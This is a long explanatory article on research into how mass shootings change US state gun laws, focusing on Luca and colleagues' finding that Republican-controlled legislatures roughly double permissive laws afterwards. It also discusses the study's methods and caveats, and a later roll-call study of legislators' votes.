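# Mass shootings followed by looser gun laws in Republican-controlled states

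## Gun laws in the American states and the idea that disasters change policy

In the year after a mass shooting, American state legislatures consider more gun bills than usual, and Republican-controlled legislatures pass roughly twice as many laws that loosen gun restrictions. Luca, Malhotra and Poliquin (2019) found this in *The Impact of Mass Shootings on Gun Policy* by comparing states across 25 years of gun legislation. They found no significant change in the number of laws that tighten restrictions.

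Gun policy changes after mass shootings, mostly at the state level, and how it changes depends on which party controls the state. This finding contradicts the common view that people argue for a few weeks and then nothing happens.

### Who writes gun law

Federal laws set a minimum by putting some limits on the firearms trade, barring certain potentially dangerous people from having guns, and restricting some types of weapon and ammunition. States choose how much to add, and Luca and colleagues call them the primary regulators of firearms. A state legislature decides who may buy a gun, which guns people may have in which places, how owners must store them, and what training they need. Cities and counties have less say than they once did because many states have passed statutes that override local gun rules. Courts also limit what states can do. Illinois banned the carrying of concealed guns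 until a federal court held the ban unconstitutional, and the legislature then had to write a permit system.

Congress rarely changes the federal minimum for gun laws. In June 2022, ten Democratic and ten Republican senators announced a modest agreement on guns. The Washington Post's *State gun-control laws have surged after high-profile mass shootings*, an analysis published that month, described it as potentially the most significant congressional response to mass gun violence in decades. The analysis also shows how differently two states can respond to the same event, in this case the recent killing of 19 children and two teachers by a gunman at a school in Uvalde, Texas. New York raised the minimum age for buying a semiautomatic rifle to 21. This is a restrictive (or tightening) law, which limits who may buy, own or carry guns, which guns, or where. In Ohio, the Republican governor, Mike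 DeWine, signed a law that cut the hours of training a school employee needs before carrying a gun on campus. This is a permissive (or loosening) law, which makes it easier to buy, own or carry guns.

Permitless carry and red-flag laws come up often in disputes over gun policy. Permitless carry, a long-standing aim of gun-rights groups, lets adults carry a handgun in public without a licence. A red-flag law lets a court order the temporary removal of guns from a person it judges dangerous. A lot of gun legislation, such as a bill that only changes which official stores certain records, is neither permissive nor restrictive in any useful sense.

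Party control matters more when one party holds both legislative chambers and the governor's office, because that party can then pass most of the bills it wants. The Post reported that the number of states under such control rose from 20 in 2002 to 37 in 2022.

Before the midterm elections of November 2026, Republicans controlled 28 of the 50 state legislatures, Democrats controlled 18, and four were divided. Democrats will likely hold 24 and Republicans 22 after the elections, ending a Republican lead that began in 2010, according to NPR's *Midterm voters ended the long-running GOP dominance in state legislatures* (2026). Texas moves from Republican to divided control because Democrats won its House for the first time in 24 years. North Carolina also moves from Republican to divided control, since Democrats won its House while recounts confirmed a Republican majority of 26 to 24 in its Senate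 (Wooten, *Election 2026*, 2026).

These tallies involve some judgement. A Republican-controlled legislature normally means one in which Republicans hold both chambers, whoever is governor. Nebraska's only chamber is officially nonpartisan, but Political Wire's *Democrats Flip State Legislatures* (2026), using a count from Fox News, lists it as Republican because Republicans lead it. Stateside's *2026 State Legislative Chamber Seats and Partisan Splits* (2026) lists both of Alaska's chambers under coalitions, although Republicans held 21 of the 40 House seats and 11 of the 20 Senate seats this year. Republican governors can also disagree with Republican legislators. In 2021 Governor Asa Hutchinson of Arkansas, a Republican, vetoed a bill from his own party that would have blocked enforcement of federal gun laws in the state.

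### What counts as a mass shooting

There is no agreed definition of a mass shooting, and counts can differ by a factor of about a hundred depending on the definition used. In the Congressional Research Service's *How to Define Mass Shootings* (2024), the analyst Jordan Cohen applied twelve definitions to one set of records for 2014 to 2023. The narrowest required four or more people to be killed in a public place, with no link to another crime or a family dispute, and gave 99 shootings. The broadest included every case in which someone aimed a gun at several people, even if nobody was hit, and gave 10,580. News reports often use the figure from the nonprofit Gun Violence Archive, which counts shootings in which four or more people are killed or wounded. Cohen's version of that count came to 4,585.

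Most of this spread comes from three disagreements: whether to require deaths (and how many), whether to include shootings during robberies or gang fights, and whether to include men who kill their families at home. Family and domestic killings make up about 42 percent of all shootings in which four or more people die. Cohen found no research-based reason to prefer one death threshold over another, and the magazine *Mother Jones* lowered its threshold from four deaths to three in 2013 to match a definition Congress had just adopted. RAND (2026), a policy research organisation, warns that differing definitions give inconsistent estimates of both how frequent mass shootings are and whether they are increasing.

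Luca and colleagues define a mass shooting narrowly, as one continuous episode in which someone unlawfully kills four or more people with a firearm, not counting the shooter. The episode must be unrelated to gangs, drugs or other crime, and at least three of the dead must be neither relatives nor romantic partners of the killer. There were 169 such shootings between 1989 and 2014, or six to seven a year. From here on, "mass shooting" has roughly this meaning unless a study uses another definition.

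The narrow definition suits the study's purpose, which was to compare states that had just had a mass shooting with states that had not. A definition that produces 450 or more cases a year would leave many states with a shooting every year and few states to compare them with. However, the narrow definition also means that the study cannot show how legislators react to the far more common shootings in which most of the victims survive.

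Mass shootings by this definition caused about 0.13 percent of the country's gun deaths from 1989 to 2014, and 0.34 percent of its gun murders. More than 30,000 people a year died from gunshots in that period. Over half of those deaths were suicides, and most of the rest were ordinary homicides.

More recent figures are similar, though the sources measure slightly different things. Schildkraut, Elsass and colleagues (2026), in *Mass Public Shootings in America*, counted 20 mass public shootings in 2025, with 36 people killed. Their definition sets no minimum number of deaths, and with 36 deaths in total, at most nine of the shootings could have killed four or more people. If there were at least 30,000 gun deaths in 2025, those 36 were at most 0.12 percent of them. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, uses homicides instead of all gun deaths. It estimates that mass shooters killed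 about 0.15 percent of homicide victims from 1966 to 2024, and 0.7 percent in 2017, the deadliest year.

A legislator who cared only about the total number of gun deaths would have little reason to do more after a mass shooting than before it, because one more shooting barely changes the total and seldom provides much evidence about which laws work. If legislatures respond anyway, it is most likely because the shooting changes what people pay attention to.

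### Why a disaster opens the door to new laws

Political scientists developed the idea that disasters change policy long before anyone counted gun bills. In *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies* (1984), John Kingdon asked why some subjects reach the top of a government's agenda while others, just as serious, wait for years. He described three streams that run more or less independently: problems that people notice, proposals that specialists keep ready, and the political mood, including who holds office. Occasionally the streams meet and create what Kingdon called a policy window, a short period in which a legislature is unusually open to change on an issue. A window can be opened by an election or by a focusing event, meaning a sudden, harmful and widely noticed event that draws attention to a policy problem.

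In Kingdon's account, proposals usually exist before the disaster. Their backers have waited years for a problem to attach them to, and the proposal may only loosely fit the problem. Some of the permissive gun laws that follow shootings seem to follow this pattern. Experts told the Post that many of them belong to long campaigns, such as the one for permitless carry, and are not always a response to a particular massacre.

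Frank Baumgartner and Bryan Jones studied longer periods in *Agendas and Instability in American Politics* (1993). They found that policy on a subject tends to stay much the same for years and then change a great deal at once. It stays the same because a small circle of officials and interest groups manages it, and the public, if it thinks about the subject at all, accepts their description of it. A burst of attention brings in outsiders and ends the circle's control. What follows depends on whether the attention is favorable or critical. Enthusiasm for nuclear power in the 1950s led to the creation of institutions to promote it, and later criticism led to their dismantling.

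Thomas Birkland's *After Disaster* (1997) compared earthquakes, hurricanes, oil spills and nuclear accidents. It counted something as a potential focusing event only if it was sudden and fairly rare, it did harm or revealed that greater harm was possible, the harm fell on a particular place or community, and the public and policymakers learned of it at about the same time. Mass shootings easily meet these conditions. Birkland's main finding was that disasters changed policy most where an organised group was ready to use them. Scientists and engineers had a list of measures they wanted taken on earthquakes. No comparable group lobbied on hurricanes, which did less to change the agenda.

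All three accounts give reason to expect news coverage, hearings and bills after a mass shooting, but none alone gives a reason to expect stricter gun laws. That requires the further assumption that everyone will see the same problem in the disaster. This is nearly true of oil spills, since hardly anyone responds to one by concluding that tankers had too many safety rules. After a school shooting, however, one legislator blames the sale of the gun, while another blames the lack of armed teachers. Both can sincerely propose a bill that week in response to the shooting.

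### Which party gains from the attention

Luca and colleagues use a theory about election campaigns to predict the direction of policy change. John Petrocik argued in 1996 that voters credit each party with handling certain issues well, so candidates try to make the election about the issues their own party "owns". Here, a party owns an issue if its voters think it handles the issue well, which gives it reason to act when the issue is in the news. William Riker wrote the same year that when one side has the advantage on an issue, the other side tends to drop it and talk about something else.

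Applied to legislatures, the argument is that a shooting puts guns in the news, and the party that owns the gun issue uses the opportunity to please its voters by passing the kind of law they like. Luca and colleagues judge that the Republican Party owned the issue during the years of the study. Its voters tended to favour wider gun rights, often believed that looser gun laws reduce crime, and were readier than Democratic voters to take political action over guns. On this argument, a party that passes a permissive law after a massacre is doing what its supporters already wanted, at a time when they are paying attention.

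This is plausible, but it explains less than it seems to, because Petrocik and Riker wrote about what candidates choose to talk about, not which laws legislators pass. Republican legislators may personally believe that more armed citizens make people safer, and would vote for permissive laws even without pressure from voters. That explanation is simpler and fits the laws just as well. Luca and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot separate legislators' own beliefs from pressure by constituents or interest groups. Riker's half of the theory also fits badly. If Republicans own the issue, Democrats should change the subject after a shooting, but they don't. The Post found that the number of new restrictive laws jumps in the year or two after high-profile massacres, mostly in states that Democrats run.

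A party's ownership of an issue can also weaken. Glenn Youngkin, a Republican and longtime National Rifle Association member, declined to fill out the group's endorsement questionnaire when he ran for governor of Virginia in 2021. Many pundits thought this may have helped him win.

### How to compare states fairly

Suppose a state passes more gun laws in the year after a shooting than in the year before. The shooting may have caused the rise, or gun laws may have been increasing everywhere. Difference-in-differences is a method for telling these apart. It compares the change in places where an event happened with the change over the same period in places where it did not. Here is an invented example, with gun bills introduced in two states:

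| | Year before | Year after | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| State A (had a shooting) | 10 | 18 | +8 |
| State B (had none) | 20 | 24 | +4 |

State B had no shooting and still gained four bills, so four is the best guess at how many State A would have gained without one. The other four of the eight bills State A gained count as the effect of the shooting. State B always has more bills, but this does not affect the estimate because the comparison uses only the changes. The estimate does rely on the assumption that both states would have changed by the same amount without the shooting, which no one can observe directly.

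Luca and colleagues work in proportions instead of plain differences, which suits states of very different size. State B's bills grew by a fifth. Had State A's done the same, it would have had 12, and 18 is half as many again, so the effect is 50 percent. Their model does this for all fifty states at once:

expected count = exp(state + year + state trend + β × shooting last year + controls)

The state term accounts for lasting differences between states, the year term accounts for changes common to all states, and the trend allows for gradual change specific to each state. The coefficient β measures the effect of the shooting. In the invented example, β would be about 0.41, because exp(0.41) is about 1.5.

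If a massacre is so shocking that every state reacts, the year term subtracts that reaction, because it appears in State B as well as State A. Luca and colleagues acknowledge this and suggest that the full effect of mass shootings on policy may be larger than their estimates.

The subtraction can also make an increase in permissive laws look larger than it was, though. The Post looked at the whole country after the most notorious shootings and found that fewer states passed permissive laws. Ten states did so in the year before the 2012 massacres at Sandy Hook Elementary School in Connecticut and a cinema in Aurora, Colorado, and only four did in each of the two years after. If other states hold back in this way while the state that had the shooting carries on as before, difference-in-differences will show an increase there, even though that state passed no more permissive laws than it did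 the previous year. Few of the 169 shootings drew nearly as much attention as Sandy Hook, so this probably accounts for little of the doubling. The doubling is measured against what other states were doing at the time, so a newspaper's national count can fall in the same year without contradicting it.

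## Counts of bills and laws after mass shootings, 1990–2014

To compare the states, Luca and colleagues searched LexisNexis, a commercial legal database, for every state bill on firearms from 1990 to 2014. They found 20,409 bills, of which 3,199, or about one in six, became law. They left out resolutions, executive orders and referendums.

The total of more than 20,400 bills covers every gun bill proposed in every state over 25 years, whether or not a shooting came first. MPR News' *After mass shootings, action on gun legislation soars at state level* incorrectly reported that legislators had proposed these bills "following mass shooting events".

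The unit of analysis is the state-year, or one state in one calendar year, and 50 states over 25 years make 1,250 state-years. The average state-year had 16 gun bills and 2.6 new gun laws, but a few very active legislatures raised these averages. The medians were ten bills and one law. About 12 percent of state-years, or roughly 150, had at least one mass shooting.

### Deciding which laws loosen and which tighten

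Luca and colleagues hired paralegals through Upwork, a website for freelancers, to classify the laws by their effect on gun control. For each law, two paralegals read a short summary and marked whether the law tightened gun control, loosened it, did both, or did neither, or whether the summary was too vague to judge. A law lowering the minimum age for buying a handgun from 21 to 18 counted as loosening, and a new felony of firing a gun within 1,000 feet of a school counted as tightening. A law letting parole officers carry loaded guns on their way to work counted as neutral because it did not affect the general public.

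The researchers read the full text of some laws themselves and paid the paralegals a bonus for matching their answers. When both paralegals called a law restrictive, they were right 93 percent of the time, and when both called it permissive, 90 percent.

However, the two paralegals gave the same answer for only about 52 percent of the laws, partly because some summaries were confusing. One law barred cities and counties from suing gun manufacturers, which loosens regulation, but some paralegals thought it both loosened and tightened regulation, perhaps because "bars" sounds like a restriction. Luca and colleagues included a law in their analysis of direction only if both paralegals agreed. That left 872 restrictive laws and 312 permissive ones, together 37 percent of all the gun laws passed.

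### The statistical model

In the model set out earlier, β measures the effect of a shooting. For permissive and restrictive laws, the model omits the separate trend for each state. The shooting variable equals one if the state had any mass shootings in the previous calendar year and zero otherwise, so two shootings in a year count the same as one.

This is a Poisson regression, a standard method for counts. It suits gun laws because it can include the many state-years with a count of zero. A simpler regression on the logarithm of the number of laws would drop those years, because zero has no logarithm. The Poisson model also never predicts a negative number of laws.

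The controls cover the party of the legislature and governor, unemployment, income, education, age, race, and the shares of veterans and divorced people. They also cover the legislative calendar, because some legislatures meet only every other year and most begin a two-year session in odd-numbered years. Legislators introduce about 59 percent more gun bills in the first year of a session than in the second, a much larger difference than the average effect of a shooting. Without this control, a shooting just before a new session would seem to have caused a large increase in bills.

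To compare the parties, Luca and colleagues replace the single β with separate coefficients for Republican-controlled legislatures, Democratic-controlled legislatures, and legislatures where each party holds a chamber. The analysis of permissive laws covers only 1,175 state-years because three states had no laws that both paralegals called permissive in any of the 25 years. A state whose count is always zero has no variation for the model to compare.

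### The rise in bills

A mass shooting raises the number of gun bills introduced in the state the following year by about 15 percent, or 2.4 extra bills in an average state. The 95 percent confidence interval runs from about 1 percent to 32 percent, so the evidence for some increase is fairly good, but the size of the increase is uncertain.

Deadlier shootings have larger effects. Each additional death is associated with about 2 percent more bills. Luca and colleagues also re-ran the analysis in two-year blocks, in case alternating busy and quiet years were distorting the result. The estimate was less precise but similar in size, at about 3.5 extra bills for an average state.

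They then estimated that one death in a mass shooting has the same effect on bills as about 125 deaths in ordinary gun homicides. This figure is much less certain than it looks. It is the effect of mass shooting deaths (1.427 per 100,000 residents in the model with all the controls) divided by the effect of ordinary gun homicides (0.011). The second number has a standard error of 0.048, so the true effect could easily be zero, and dividing by a number close to zero can give almost any large number. If the true effect of ordinary homicides were at the top of its confidence interval, the ratio would be about 14.

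The ratio also changed between versions of the study, from 66, as reported in Quartz's *Harvard researchers uncover what happens with US gun laws after mass shootings*, to about 80 in the revised working paper of October 2016 and 125 in the 2019 version. Luca and colleagues call the result suggestive and list several problems with it, including that ordinary homicides are less random than mass shootings and that their victims differ in ways that might affect how legislators respond. The evidence supports the claim that a mass shooting death affects legislatures far more than an ordinary gun homicide does, but it does not establish how many times more.

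### News coverage

If shootings affect legislatures by drawing attention to guns, the shootings that get the most attention should have the largest effects. Luca and colleagues tested this with the Vanderbilt Television News Archive, which catalogues the evening news on ABC, CBS and NBC. They added up the seconds of gun-related news in the ten days beginning with each shooting. To avoid counting wars, they excluded stories that named a foreign country. Gun coverage roughly quadrupled right after a shooting and stayed above normal for about a week.

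Each hour of this coverage is associated with about 13 percent more gun bills in the state where the shooting happened. Once the model includes coverage, the estimated effect of a shooting with no coverage falls to about 7 percent and is no longer statistically significant.

An hour is a lot of television news, however. In more than half of the state-years with a mass shooting, the networks gave it less than about 18 minutes in total. The shootings with the most coverage were Sandy Hook, the attack on Gabrielle Giffords in Arizona, Virginia Tech, the Aurora cinema and Columbine High School. All had high death tolls except the attack on Giffords, a member of Congress. Coverage follows the death toll so closely that Luca and colleagues could not separate the effects of the two. They call attention a "plausible mechanism", which seems about right. The test covers only bills introduced, so it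 provides no evidence that coverage affects which laws pass.

### The difference between the parties

The table shows the change in the year after a mass shooting, converted from Luca and colleagues' coefficients, with 95 percent confidence intervals in brackets.

| | Republican-controlled legislature | Democratic-controlled legislature |
|---|---|---|
| Gun bills introduced | +50% (+16% to +93%) | +11% (−5% to +30%) |
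| All gun laws enacted | +33% (+9% to +61%) | +8% (−13% to +33%) |
| Permissive laws enacted | +123% (+34% to +270%) | −22% (−63% to +68%) |
| Restrictive laws enacted | 0% (−37% to +59%) | +1% (−24% to +33%) |

After a mass shooting, Republican-controlled legislatures introduce more gun bills and enact more gun laws, including about twice as many permissive ones. None of the changes in Democratic-controlled legislatures or those split between the parties is statistically significant.

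Two estimates do not necessarily differ just because one is statistically significant and the other is not. The gap between Republicans and Democrats is statistically significant for bills but not for the total number of laws. For permissive laws, a rough calculation that treats the two estimates as independent puts the gap at about 2.2 standard errors, which would be significant at the usual threshold.

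Michael Luca, a co-author of the paper, told Quartz that both parties respond to a tragedy but are "more opportunistic about pushing the things they would have wanted" before it. The estimates support this for Republicans but not for Democrats, at least in the laws that pass.

### Why the reported percentages differ

Accounts of the study put the rise in permissive laws at 75, 115 or 120 percent, while the table above puts it at 123 percent. The figures differ mostly because people convert a coefficient into a percentage in different ways.

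The coefficient for permissive laws in Republican-controlled legislatures is 0.800 in the model with demographic controls, which converts directly to a 123 percent increase (exp(0.800) − 1). Without those controls, the coefficient is 0.853, or a 135 percent increase. The 2019 text gives 115 percent, which matches neither conversion.

That lower figure matches a correction from Kennedy (1981), in *Estimation with Correctly Interpreted Dummy Variables in Semilogarithmic Equations*. The exponential function curves upward, so an estimate that is too high by some amount inflates the percentage more than an equally large error in the other direction lowers it. The direct conversion is therefore slightly too high on average. The economist Marc Bellemare sets out Kennedy's formula, which subtracts half the squared standard error before converting:

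exp(0.800 − ½ × 0.259²) − 1 = exp(0.766) − 1 ≈ 1.15, or 115 percent

The same correction gives the 2019 text's other figures for Republican-controlled legislatures, a 48 percent rise in bills and a 32 percent rise in all gun laws. Economists disagree about whether the correction is worth making. Gorajek (2019) argues in *The Well-meaning Economist* that it is an unnecessary complication for models of the logarithm of an outcome, the kind Kennedy wrote about.

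The study came out in the *Journal of Public Economics* in 2020. UCLA Anderson Review's summary, *The Odd History of Gun Legislation Following Mass Shootings*, gives increases of 50 percent in bills and 120 percent in permissive laws. These appear to be rounded direct conversions of the study's coefficients. The underlying estimate does not seem to have changed, since Luca and colleagues' slides for a 2021 economics conference still show a coefficient of 0.800.

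The 75 percent in the 2016 working paper corresponds to a coefficient of about 0.56, so the researchers must have changed their data or their model between 2016 and 2019. The change is smaller than one standard error of the later estimate, so it is less worrying than it first appears. All of these figures also fall well inside the confidence interval, which runs from a rise of about a third to almost a fourfold increase. "Roughly doubled" is a fair summary, and the difference between 115 and 123 percent doesn't matter in practice.

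### How many laws this amounts to

The average state passed 0.25 permissive laws a year, or one every four years. Doubling that rate adds about one permissive law for every four states that have a shooting. Republican-controlled legislatures pass somewhat more permissive laws than others even in years without a mass shooting, so their increase may be closer to one law for every three states.

The finding also depends on a small number of laws nationally. Republicans controlled about a third of legislatures over the period, and about 12 percent of state-years had a mass shooting. If party control and shootings were unrelated, about 50 state-years would combine a Republican-controlled legislature with a recent shooting. At the rates above, shootings would have led to about 15 to 20 extra permissive laws across the country in 25 years. This rough calculation leaves out permissive laws on which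 the paralegals disagreed.

A small number of laws could still matter a lot. A law allowing permitless carry changes the rules for every adult in a state, while another permissive law might affect only a few people. Luca and colleagues count them equally, so their result measures how often legislatures loosened the law but gives little information about how far. They did check for one version of this problem, that legislators might pass trivial laws after a shooting to look busy. The number of neutral laws did not rise significantly, although that estimate is also imprecise.

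The study also cannot show whether the new laws led to more or fewer deaths. Luca and colleagues tried to use mass shootings to answer that question because they change gun law at unpredictable times, but there were too few shootings for the method to work.

### Restrictive laws may have risen too

The study's abstract reports no significant effect of mass shootings on restrictive laws, but this does not rule one out. In Republican-controlled legislatures, the confidence interval runs from a 37 percent decrease to a 59 percent increase, so the study could have missed a fairly large change in either direction.

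Restrictive laws are also more common than permissive ones, at 0.70 per state-year, so a smaller percentage increase can add more laws. A 59 percent rise from that average would be about 0.4 extra laws per shooting, compared with about 0.3 extra permissive laws from the estimated doubling. The results therefore don't rule out that Republican-controlled legislatures added as many restrictive laws as permissive ones. The best estimate is that they added no extra restrictive laws, but the evidence for that is weak.

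Luca and colleagues mention in a footnote that the number of restrictive laws did rise significantly, under both parties, after shootings in which ten or more people died. This fits the Washington Post's finding that restrictive laws jump after high-profile massacres. The footnote's result rests on only 11 state-years, too few to support a firm conclusion. Still, most people have these shootings in mind when they ask whether a massacre changes the law, and the paper's main result about restrictive laws may be wrong for them.

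The effect of mass shootings is hard to detect in Democratic-controlled states partly because they regularly pass restrictive gun laws. MPR News gives the example of California, whose governor signed six gun-control bills in 2016, many of them in response to a shooting in San Bernardino that killed 14 people. California had passed 11 gun laws in 2013 and four in 2014, so six was not unusual. The shooting may have affected what the laws contained, or which bills came first, without changing how many passed, and a study that counts laws would miss those effects.

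### The laws nobody could classify

After a mass shooting, Republican-controlled legislatures enact about 32 percent more gun laws, or about 0.8 extra laws at the national average of 2.56 per state-year. The doubling of permissive laws accounts for only about 0.3 of these. Restrictive laws account for none, and neutral laws for very little. Most of the remaining 0.5 must be laws that the paralegals disagreed on or considered unclear or mixed.

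So the direction of more than half of the extra laws is unknown. These figures use national averages for Republican states and don't account for wide margins of error, but the gap is large enough to take seriously.

Some of the unclassified laws were probably permissive. Both paralegals agreed with the researchers on only 60 percent of the laws that the researchers had read in full and judged permissive. If that rate holds for the whole set, the real number of extra permissive laws per shooting is closer to 0.5 than 0.3. The rate for restrictive laws was 67 percent, so the paralegals missed many of those too.

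If the paralegals overlooked the same share of permissive laws every year, say 40 percent, the counts would be too low but the estimated doubling would not change. The estimate could be too high, however, if permissive laws are easier to recognise after a shooting. A summary that says teachers may carry guns in school is easier to classify than one describing a technical change to a permit statute. If shootings lead legislators to pass more laws of the first kind, some of the apparent increase could come from clearer summaries. Luca and colleagues found that the paralegals did no worse on long summaries than on short ones, which is mildly reassuring but does not address this possibility directly. Reading the full text of the 1,518 disputed laws would be tedious but would settle the question.

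### Did the shootings cause the change?

The comparison between states is valid only if the timing of shootings is unrelated to other causes of gun legislation. Luca and colleagues tested whether 32 variables, including recent gun bills, recent gun laws and specific gun policies, predicted a mass shooting in a state. Only unemployment did, and with 32 variables, one or two would reach statistical significance by chance. Higher unemployment is also associated with fewer gun bills, so it would tend to hide an effect of shootings and could not have created one.

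They also removed each state from the data in turn, and the results never changed much, so Texas or Florida alone cannot explain the finding. In the 2021 slides, they add that the results hold when each state has its own time trend. This makes it less likely that the finding only reflects Republican states loosening their laws faster than other states throughout the period.

Luca and colleagues also tested whether their method tended to find effects where there were none. They randomly assigned fake shootings to state-years that had no real one, matching the rate of real shootings in each state, and reran the analysis 1,000 times. For permissive laws in Republican-controlled legislatures, the real shootings gave a test statistic (the estimate divided by its standard error) of 3.09, while 99 percent of the runs with fake shootings gave a statistic below 1.73.

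The results for the fake shootings lean negative, although they should centre on zero. Five percent fell below −2.27, and 5 percent rose above 1.09. This is probably because real shootings stayed in the data during the test. The years after real shootings had a higher number of permissive laws, and these years were part of the comparison for the fake shootings, so the fake shootings appeared to reduce legislation.

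Adjusting for this raises the 99 percent mark to about 2.3, still well below the test statistic of 3.09 for permissive laws. The increase in bills, a less surprising finding, has weaker statistical support. Its test statistic of 2.07 is above the adjusted 95 percent mark of about 1.9 but below the adjusted 99 percent mark of about 2.6.

The result also holds after correcting for multiple tests. Luca and colleagues looked at two kinds of law under three kinds of legislature, which gave them six chances to find an effect. If there were no real effect, the probability of a test statistic at least as extreme as 3.09 would be about 0.002. Multiplying that by six, a deliberately harsh correction, gives 0.012.

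### Effects the method would miss

Every state may have reacted to Sandy Hook, and the year term would remove such a shared reaction. Luca and colleagues mark a possible "Sandy Hook Effect" in their slides, on a chart of gun bills and laws nationwide.

A narrower problem is that a shooting might affect nearby states. Luca and colleagues found no sign that a shooting in a bordering state changes the number of gun bills or laws. When they separated the results by party and direction, only one of twelve estimates was significant. It showed that Republican-controlled legislatures passed about 23 percent fewer restrictive laws after a shooting in a bordering state. The result disappeared when they looked at shootings in the same Census division (one of nine official groups of states) instead, so it may well be chance.

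The model also estimates effects only one year ahead. In an article for The Fulcrum, the researchers mention that Texas stopped requiring a licence to carry a handgun in 2021, two years after a gunman attacked a Walmart in El Paso. Their method would not count that law as a response to the shooting because it came in the second year. If other legislatures take as long, the one-year estimate is too low. But a longer delay also makes it harder to argue that the shooting caused the law.

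### Explaining the Republican response

Luca and colleagues explain the pattern by issue ownership. They also cite earlier research, which found that supporters of gun rights were more likely than supporters of gun control to write letters or give money for their cause, and that gun-control organisations had less than a tenth of the National Rifle Association's membership. A Republican legislator who loosened the law after a shooting could therefore expect more notice and reward from supporters than a Democrat who tightened it.

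The researchers inferred which party voters trusted on guns from national surveys and earlier studies. They did not measure that trust in each state or check whether the response was larger where that trust was stronger, so none of this tests the theory.

They did test one alternative explanation, that legislatures respond to how many of their constituents own guns. No good yearly count of gun owners exists for each state, so they used a common substitute, the share of suicides that involve a firearm. The response to a shooting did not vary significantly with this measure, and the estimate for Republican-controlled legislatures barely changed when they controlled for it (0.787, compared with 0.800). They conclude that public support for guns is probably not the main cause.

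That conclusion is somewhat stronger than the evidence supports. Gun ownership and Republican control tend to go together, which makes their effects hard to separate with so few shootings. When the model allows the response to vary with both at once, the standard error on the Republican estimate triples. The test also measures how many people own guns, while issue ownership is about how strongly they feel. A state's gun owners could be few but very active in politics, or many but not very active.

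### Evidence since 2014

No one appears to have replicated the study or extended it past 2014. This gap matters because the politics of guns has changed since then. UCLA Anderson Review describes a better-funded and better-organised gun-control movement, including Everytown for Gun Safety, founded after Sandy Hook with backing from former New York mayor Michael Bloomberg. The Giffords Law Center, which campaigns for gun control, counted 42 laws tightening gun rules in 2020 and 14 loosening them.

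Those numbers are consistent with the study. Restrictive laws outnumbered permissive ones by almost three to one in its data too, and a national total doesn't show what happened in states that had just had a shooting. The numbers could also mean that Democratic-controlled legislatures now respond more than they did. Christopher Poliquin, who co-wrote the study, expects something like this. He told UCLA Anderson Review that whenever guns are in the news, there will now be well-informed advocates of stricter laws with specific policies ready. Birkland found that similarly prepared advocates helped bring about policy change after earthquakes.

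Around the time the study appeared, econometricians showed that models with state and year terms can give misleading estimates when the effect of an event differs between places or lasts longer than the model assumes. In this study, a state returns to the comparison group two years after its shooting. If it is still passing extra permissive laws by then, those laws raise the comparison group's count and the estimated effect is too small. Newer methods choose the comparison states more carefully, but nobody appears to have applied them to these data.

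A new study would be easier now. *Development of the RAND State Firearm Law Database and Supporting Materials* (Hoch, Nabel and colleagues, 2026) documents a free database that tracks each state's gun laws over time, with new laws added in 2025. A researcher could combine it with a list of shootings and a record of which party held each legislature. That would add about ten years of data, including several of the deadliest shootings in American history, and might show whether the number of restrictive laws actually rises after the worst massacres.

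## How legislators vote after a shooting, and who presses them

A legislature can pass more permissive gun laws because its members have changed their minds, or because the same members get more chances to vote for what they already wanted. Counting laws doesn't show which happened, but roll-call votes, which record how each legislator voted, can help. In *Are Politicians Responsive to Mass Shootings?*, Chen and Kappelman (2026) used these votes to score 14,585 state legislators on gun policy. They found that a mass shooting in a legislator's own district does not, on average, change how that legislator votes on guns.

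### Turning votes into a score

Chen and Kappelman gathered votes on gun bills from all 50 states for 2011 to 2022. They classified the bills using internal records from the Giffords Law Center, which had marked 15,299 state bills as strengthening gun control, weakening it or leaving it unchanged. Because a campaign group's markings could be biased, research assistants coded a sample of the bills separately. The assistants agreed with Giffords 73.5 percent of the time and with each other 80 percent of the time, and most of the mismatches involved budget bills that mentioned guns in passing. This is decent agreement, and better than Luca and colleagues got from their paralegals.

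The score comes from comparing legislators in pairs. In the Bradley-Terry model, a standard way to rank things from paired comparisons, each legislator gets a number such that:

log-odds that A supports restrictions more than B = A's number − B's number

If A and B have equal numbers, each has a 50 percent chance under the model of being the more restrictive. If A's number is one higher, A's chance is about 73 percent. To compare different years, Chen and Kappelman then converted these numbers to an existing scale of state legislators' general ideology, on which conservatives score higher. A higher number on the final scale, which they call the Gun Issue Score, therefore means a more permissive record.

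The score correlates fairly well (0.58 across 5,095 people) with the letter grades that the National Rifle Association (NRA) gives legislators. It also picks up more change, because most NRA grades stay the same from one election to the next.

However, Chen and Kappelman redo the conversion for every state and year, which would remove most of the shift if a whole legislature became more permissive after a shooting. Their study can show whether the legislator whose district had the shooting moved relative to others, but it is poorly suited to detecting a shift across the whole legislature.

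### Almost no change on average

Chen and Kappelman counted 68 mass shootings from 2011 to 2022. They needed at least two scores for a legislator before the shooting and one after, which left 53 shootings and 90 affected legislators. They excluded the 2022 shooting in Uvalde because the Texas legislature did not meet again until 2023.

They use a form of difference-in-differences that makes a separate comparison for each shooting and then combines the results. The comparison group includes only legislators who never had a shooting in their district, which avoids the problem of returning states in Luca and colleagues' study.

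The table gives the estimated change in the first session after a shooting. The subgroup intervals are calculated from Chen and Kappelman's standard errors.

| Affected legislators | Number | Change in score | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 90 | +0.024 | −0.105 to +0.152 |
| Democrats | 48 | +0.06 | −0.09 to +0.21 |
| Republicans | 42 | 0.00 | −0.15 to +0.14 |
| After a school shooting | 11 | +0.11 | −0.39 to +0.61 |
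| After nine or more deaths | 28 | +0.10 | −0.16 to +0.37 |

The scores have a standard deviation of 0.732, so the interval for all legislators rules out an average shift of more than about a fifth of a standard deviation towards looser laws, or a seventh towards stricter ones, which makes this a fairly precise null result. Widening the definition of "affected" to legislators within 5, 25, 50 or 100 miles of the shooting didn't change the result, and neither did scoring votes with a more common statistical method.

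The result for school shootings is much weaker. It covers only six shootings and 11 legislators, and the interval includes a shift of 0.8 standard deviations. Chen and Kappelman call the effect negligible, but their data cannot show that.

An average of zero can also result from legislators moving in opposite directions. Chen and Kappelman tested 48 of the shootings individually and found that six had effects outside the range expected from chance. Chance should produce two or three, and if the tests were independent, it would produce six or more only about 3 percent of the time, though Chen and Kappelman describe six as only slightly more than chance would produce. Some shootings may well have changed some votes. For example, affected Republicans in Michigan became much more permissive, while those in California became somewhat more restrictive. But most estimates for single shootings involve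 one to three legislators, so it is hard to tell which effects are real.

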